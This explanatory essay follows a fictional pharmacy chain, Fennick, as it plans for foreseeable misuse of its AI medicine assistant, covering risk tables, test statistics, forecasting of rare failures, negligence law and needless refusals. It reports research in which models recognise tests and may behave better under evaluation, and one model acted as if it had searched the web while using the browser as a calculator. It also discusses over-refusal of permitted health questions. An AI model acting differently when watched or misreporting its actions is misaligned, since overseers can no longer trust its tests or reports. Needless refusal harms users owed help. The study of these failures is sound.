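Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, can reveal requests that nobody has made yet. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends involving security, product, operations, user experience, policy and ethics staff, and includes accidents as well as attacks. These exercises don't show how often a request will occur. Testers focused on clever attacks may also overlook a tired father who can't remember whether he has already given his daughter her medicine.

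**Model makers' documentation** describes known weaknesses and test results for the model in general, without Fennick's instructions and prescription records. Published test results can also be a weak guide to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports. When the real rate of a banned type of content changed substantially between two models, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change little better than chance (54% of the time).

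### Sorting eight requests

Fennick ends up with several hundred examples, which it sorts by purpose, predictability and possible harm. Eight of them look like this:

| Request | Within the purpose? | Predictable? | Worst plausible harm | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When can I pick up my next refill?" | Yes | Yes | Days without an essential medicine | Show the date from the customer's record |
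| "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" | Partly | Yes | Serious bleeding | Quote the leaflet and offer a pharmacist |
| "I forgot yesterday's tablet. Do I take two today?" | Partly | Yes | Overdose | Quote the leaflet and offer a pharmacist |
| "I've taken too many paracetamol. Can it wait until morning?" | No | Yes | Death | Fixed emergency reply |
| "How many of these would kill someone?" | No | Yes | Death | Give no figure, offer a crisis line and a person to talk to |
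| "What is my ex-wife taking?" | No | Yes | Stalking or blackmail | No access to other people's records |
| "Write a poem for my pharmacist" | No | Yes | None | Write it |
| A customer lets the assistant control a home-made pill dispenser | No | Not at launch | Death | No specific control |

The ibuprofen and missed-tablet questions fall only partly within the intended use. Leaflets usually cover both subjects, and the assistant is meant to quote them. But the customer wants to know what to do about their own tablets, which is a decision for a pharmacist. Few customers will notice the difference between quoting a leaflet and making that decision, so Fennick should treat requests for a personal decision as foreseeable misuse and make the pharmacist easy to reach.

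The question about a lethal dose is also foreseeable misuse. It could come from a crime novelist, a worried parent or someone who is thinking of suicide. Fennick cannot distinguish between them, and a novelist can manage without a figure from a pharmacy.

### Is everything foreseeable?

An obvious objection is that Fennick's list would never be finished. With 2 million conversations a year, a one-in-a-million request will turn up about twice, so Fennick could predict that nearly anything will happen.

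The list is easier to manage if it contains kinds of requests rather than individual sentences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sorted half a million health conversations into only 12 main kinds. Fennick does not have to imagine every medicine a customer might take twice by mistake, because one plan for suspected overdoses can cover them all.

Fennick also needs a cut-off. For example, it could analyse any kind of request that it expects at least 100 times a year, and any kind that could be fatal and that it expects at least once in ten years. The pill dispenser falls below that cut-off at launch because nothing suggests that anyone will build one. If a customer posts instructions online and others copy them, the pill dispenser belongs on the list.

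Any such numbers are partly arbitrary, and a judge who knows how a case turned out may find them too lax. A written rule with reasons is still much easier to defend than a list of whatever uses came up in a meeting. These problems also matter much less because calling a use foreseeable only obliges Fennick to think about it. Whether the chain has to prevent it depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on the burden of preventing it.

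### How often, and how bad

To estimate frequency, Fennick runs a pilot with 20,000 conversations. Ten of them, or 0.05%, are about a potentially dangerous dose that the customer has already taken. At that rate, the full service would receive 1,000 such questions a year, or about 19 a week.

With only ten cases, chance alone could put the true yearly figure anywhere between about 500 and 1,800. A pilot can be even more misleading about requests that don't occur in it. If nobody asks about a lethal dose in 20,000 conversations, the full service could still receive up to about 300 such questions a year.

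Next comes severity. Device makers put it first, but Fennick has to weigh it together with frequency.

Suppose the model answers 500 realistic versions of the overdose question, and pharmacists judge five of the answers dangerous. That is 1%, or ten dangerous answers a year. If one customer in 20 who gets such an answer is seriously harmed, Fennick can expect one serious injury every two years.

The refill question could cause more serious injuries than the overdose question, although it looks less dangerous. Suppose it makes up 20% of all conversations, or 400,000 a year, and the assistant gives the wrong date in 0.5% of them. Then 2,000 customers a year get a wrong date. If one in 1,000 of those customers runs out of something essential, such as an epilepsy drug, and comes to serious harm, that is two serious injuries a year, four times as many as from the overdose question. A company that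 thinks only about misuse could easily miss this risk.

### Controls and tests

The app can easily solve the refill problem by inserting the date directly from the pharmacy's records, so that the model never writes it. Safe design also blocks most attempts to look up an ex-wife's prescriptions, because the assistant can open only the logged-in user's record. A man who knows his ex-wife's password could still get in, as he could on any other page of the app.

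For suspected overdoses, Fennick adds a protective measure, a filter that checks for messages about a dose someone has already taken. When it finds one, the app shows a reply that pharmacists wrote in advance, with the emergency number, the poisons line and, during opening hours, a button to reach a pharmacist. The reply tells customers not to wait for symptoms, because a paracetamol overdose can damage the liver before the person feels ill.

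Fennick then tests the new arrangement on 3,000 different overdose questions, and none gets a dangerous answer. Fennick can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% the chance of 3,000 safe answers in a row would be about 5% (0.999^3000). Statisticians call this the rule of three, because dividing three by the number of tests gives the limit. With 1,000 real questions a year, that means up to about one dangerous answer a year, compared with ten before.

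Fennick also watches 15 customers use the app, the number the FDA generally recommends for each group of device users. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of the 15 runs into it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is 1.5%, and Fennick would need about 3,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The small test is still worthwhile because Fennick can see what people do after reading an answer, which it can't learn from 3,000 automated questions.

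#### Do the tests resemble real requests?

The limit of one dangerous answer a year holds only if the 3,000 questions are like the ones customers will ask. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request, even with no intention to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Tests with 3,000 neat sentences from Fennick's office may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will answer a frightened customer who types "took 2 many help".

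Testing each request only once can also make a model look safer than it is. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single answer to each. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Models can also often recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would with a customer. Williams and colleagues gave an OpenAI model records of its own work and asked which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

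Fennick can best address all three problems by taking its test questions from the pilot, with customers' permission and their names removed, and keeping the spelling mistakes. It should vary the wording, ask each question several times and attach realistic prescription records. Some tests should continue after the first answer, because customers may play down their symptoms and, as simulated patients have done, persuade a chatbot to abandon its good advice.

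### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test Fennick could afford. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate how likely they are from far fewer questions.

A question that has produced only safe answers so far may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for every test question, for instance by collecting many answers to each. Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest chances. The more questions people ask, the higher the highest of these chances is likely to be, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern.

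Suppose Fennick measures 1,000 questions. Only one in 100 has a chance of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of all has a chance of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). With ten times as many questions, the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The method assumes that it will go on shrinking by the same proportion:

| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance that the worst question gets a dangerous answer |
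|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

The published method fits a straight line to the ten highest results instead of two points. If *p* is the chance of a bad answer, the worst question's score, −log(−log *p*), rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Extreme value theory, which engineers also apply to floods, gives some reason to expect this.

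Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk from any single question among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question-set sizes they tested, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical approach.

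If the forecast is off by a factor of ten, a chance that Fennick puts at 1 in 50 could really be 1 in 5 or 1 in 500. The forecast also assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones, and nobody has checked it against billions of real requests. Fennick can use it to predict that a clean test result will not last as traffic grows, but not to show that the assistant is safe.

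Measuring such small chances is also expensive. Collecting 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 questions means paying for 10 million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20 by making a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives bad answers more often, and then correcting mathematically for the difference. Fennick only rents its model and cannot alter its internals, so it would have to ask the model's maker to do this.

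### What Fennick has to prevent

In a 1947 opinion, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for negligence. A precaution is necessary if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. Irish and EU law do not use this formula as such, but it is a convenient way to compare controls.

Suppose the overdose filter costs €30,000 a year to run and also reacts to 0.5% of ordinary conversations, or about 10,000 a year. If each took three minutes of a pharmacist's time at €50 an hour, that would add €25,000. For €55,000 a year, Fennick reduces expected serious injuries from one every two years to at most one every 20 years. That comes to roughly €120,000 for each serious injury avoided. Since some of these injuries would be deaths, few judges would accept that this was too expensive.

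Fennick could go further and have a pharmacist approve every reply. At one minute each, checking 2 million replies a year would take more than 33,000 hours and cost about €1.7 million. The checks would also catch other mistakes, but they would have to prevent about 14 serious injuries a year to match the filter's value for money. Customers would also wait much longer, even for an answer about opening hours. Fennick can reasonably decide against checking every reply and have pharmacists check a sample instead.

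Fabian Teichmann similarly reads the AI Act as requiring the provider of a high-risk system to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a standard safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". In his view, the provider may then accept the remaining risk, but should be able to explain why it is minor or why the benefits outweigh it. Because the threshold is "grossly more", a precaution may be necessary even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

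The text of the Act is arguably stricter than this. Article 9 requires reducing risks as far as "technically feasible", and having a pharmacist read every reply is feasible. But the recitals also call for proportionate measures, and if cost never counted, hardly any company could offer an assistant, so Teichmann's reading seems more workable. Article 9 may not bind Fennick directly, since an assistant that only quotes leaflets and looks up orders is probably not high-risk, but a court in a negligence case would ask similar questions.

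Teichmann also argues that the acceptable level of risk falls as technology improves. If a much better overdose filter becomes standard among pharmacies in 2028, Fennick can no longer defend its old filter by citing the calculation it made at launch.

All these calculations depend on guesses, especially the guess that one customer in 20 is seriously harmed after a dangerous answer. If the true figure were one in 200, the filter would cost about €1.2 million for each injury avoided, and the case for it would be less clear. It would probably still be worth having, because part of its cost comes from interruptions that better design can reduce.

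### Needless refusals

The other common objection is that a company that foresees more misuse will refuse more requests. Fennick's lawyers might well suggest that the assistant decline every question about health.

In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, the grader rated about four in five health conversations acceptable, and the most common rating was the safest one on the scale. If 300,000 of Fennick's conversations each year are about medicines or symptoms, and the same rates apply, a complete ban would prevent about 60,000 risky conversations and 240,000 acceptable ones. Even when the grader took each user's background into account, it rated more than half of the conversations in the sample acceptable.

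The risk also varies by topic. The grader rated as high-risk 8% to 12% of conversations about general health information, but 33% to 48% of those about symptoms or the care of a condition. Fennick can therefore let the assistant explain leaflets fairly freely, but make it much more careful when a customer describes their own problem.

If the pharmacy refuses to answer a customer's question at midnight, the customer may instead ask a general chatbot that does not know their prescriptions.

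An assistant does not have to refuse every request that its developer foresees. In Fennick's table, the assistant withholds information only about lethal doses and other people's prescriptions. It responds to the other foreseeable requests by giving an answer, quoting a leaflet, offering a pharmacist or showing the emergency reply.

The overdose filter still reacts to about 10,000 ordinary conversations a year and at most 1,000 genuine emergencies, so no more than about one emergency reply in 11 is needed. If the reply ended the conversation, thousands of customers with harmless questions would get no help, and others might learn to ignore the warning. Fennick therefore adds a button that says "I haven't taken too much" and lets the customer continue, so a false alarm delays most people by a few seconds.

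The chain should measure needless refusals as carefully as dangerous answers. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic has used Clio to look for both conversations that its safety filters flag by mistake and conversations that they miss. Fennick could have pharmacists read 500 randomly chosen refusals every three months. If they thought 150 of them (30%) should have received an answer, the chain could adjust the filter. Without such a check, it would hear mainly about the dangerous answers, because customers who get no answer seldom complain.

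### When to revise the boundary

Barrett and colleagues recommend repeating the search for misuse at important milestones and at least once a year. For Fennick, milestones would include a new advertising campaign, a new feature or a change of model.

The company should not assume that a newer model is safer. In all four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.2, it fell in India and Nigeria. The earlier rise may reflect harder questions rather than worse models, but the risk to users did not fall over that period.

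OpenAI's method for predicting such changes would suit Fennick well. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an old model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate they found after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

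Most of the largest errors arose because the test set-up did not match the real service, so Fennick would have to connect the new model to a realistic copy of its prescription system. Overall, the method was not clearly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, though it did better when a rate changed substantially. It also cannot find anything that is not in the sample. If Fennick replayed all 1,000 of last year's overdose questions and saw no dangerous reply, it could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, so it would still need its 3,000 test questions.

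A smaller company with no conversations of its own could start with public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

Customers also change how they use a product. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that people who begin by using ChatGPT for a few simple purposes gradually bring it more sensitive subjects, including their physical and mental health. Fennick's pilot may therefore underestimate how many people will eventually ask about overdoses. If that number doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the expected number of dangerous answers doubles too, even though the model is the same.

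Fennick can watch for this with simple limits. It expects about 19 overdose questions a week, and a week with 40 would almost never happen by chance. Such a jump might mean that customers trust the assistant more, that a dangerous challenge is spreading online, or that a new label is confusing people. Each would need a different response.

The chain also needs a rule for dangerous answers that get through. EU law already requires companies to correct observed misuse of AI to make sexual images, and a pharmacy should meet at least that standard. Fennick's tests allow for up to one dangerous answer a year to an overdose question. If the true rate were at that limit, the chance of two in the same month would be about 1 in 300. After a second one within a month, Fennick should assume something has changed, send all questions about doses to a pharmacist or the fixed reply, and look for the cause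 before letting the model answer them again.
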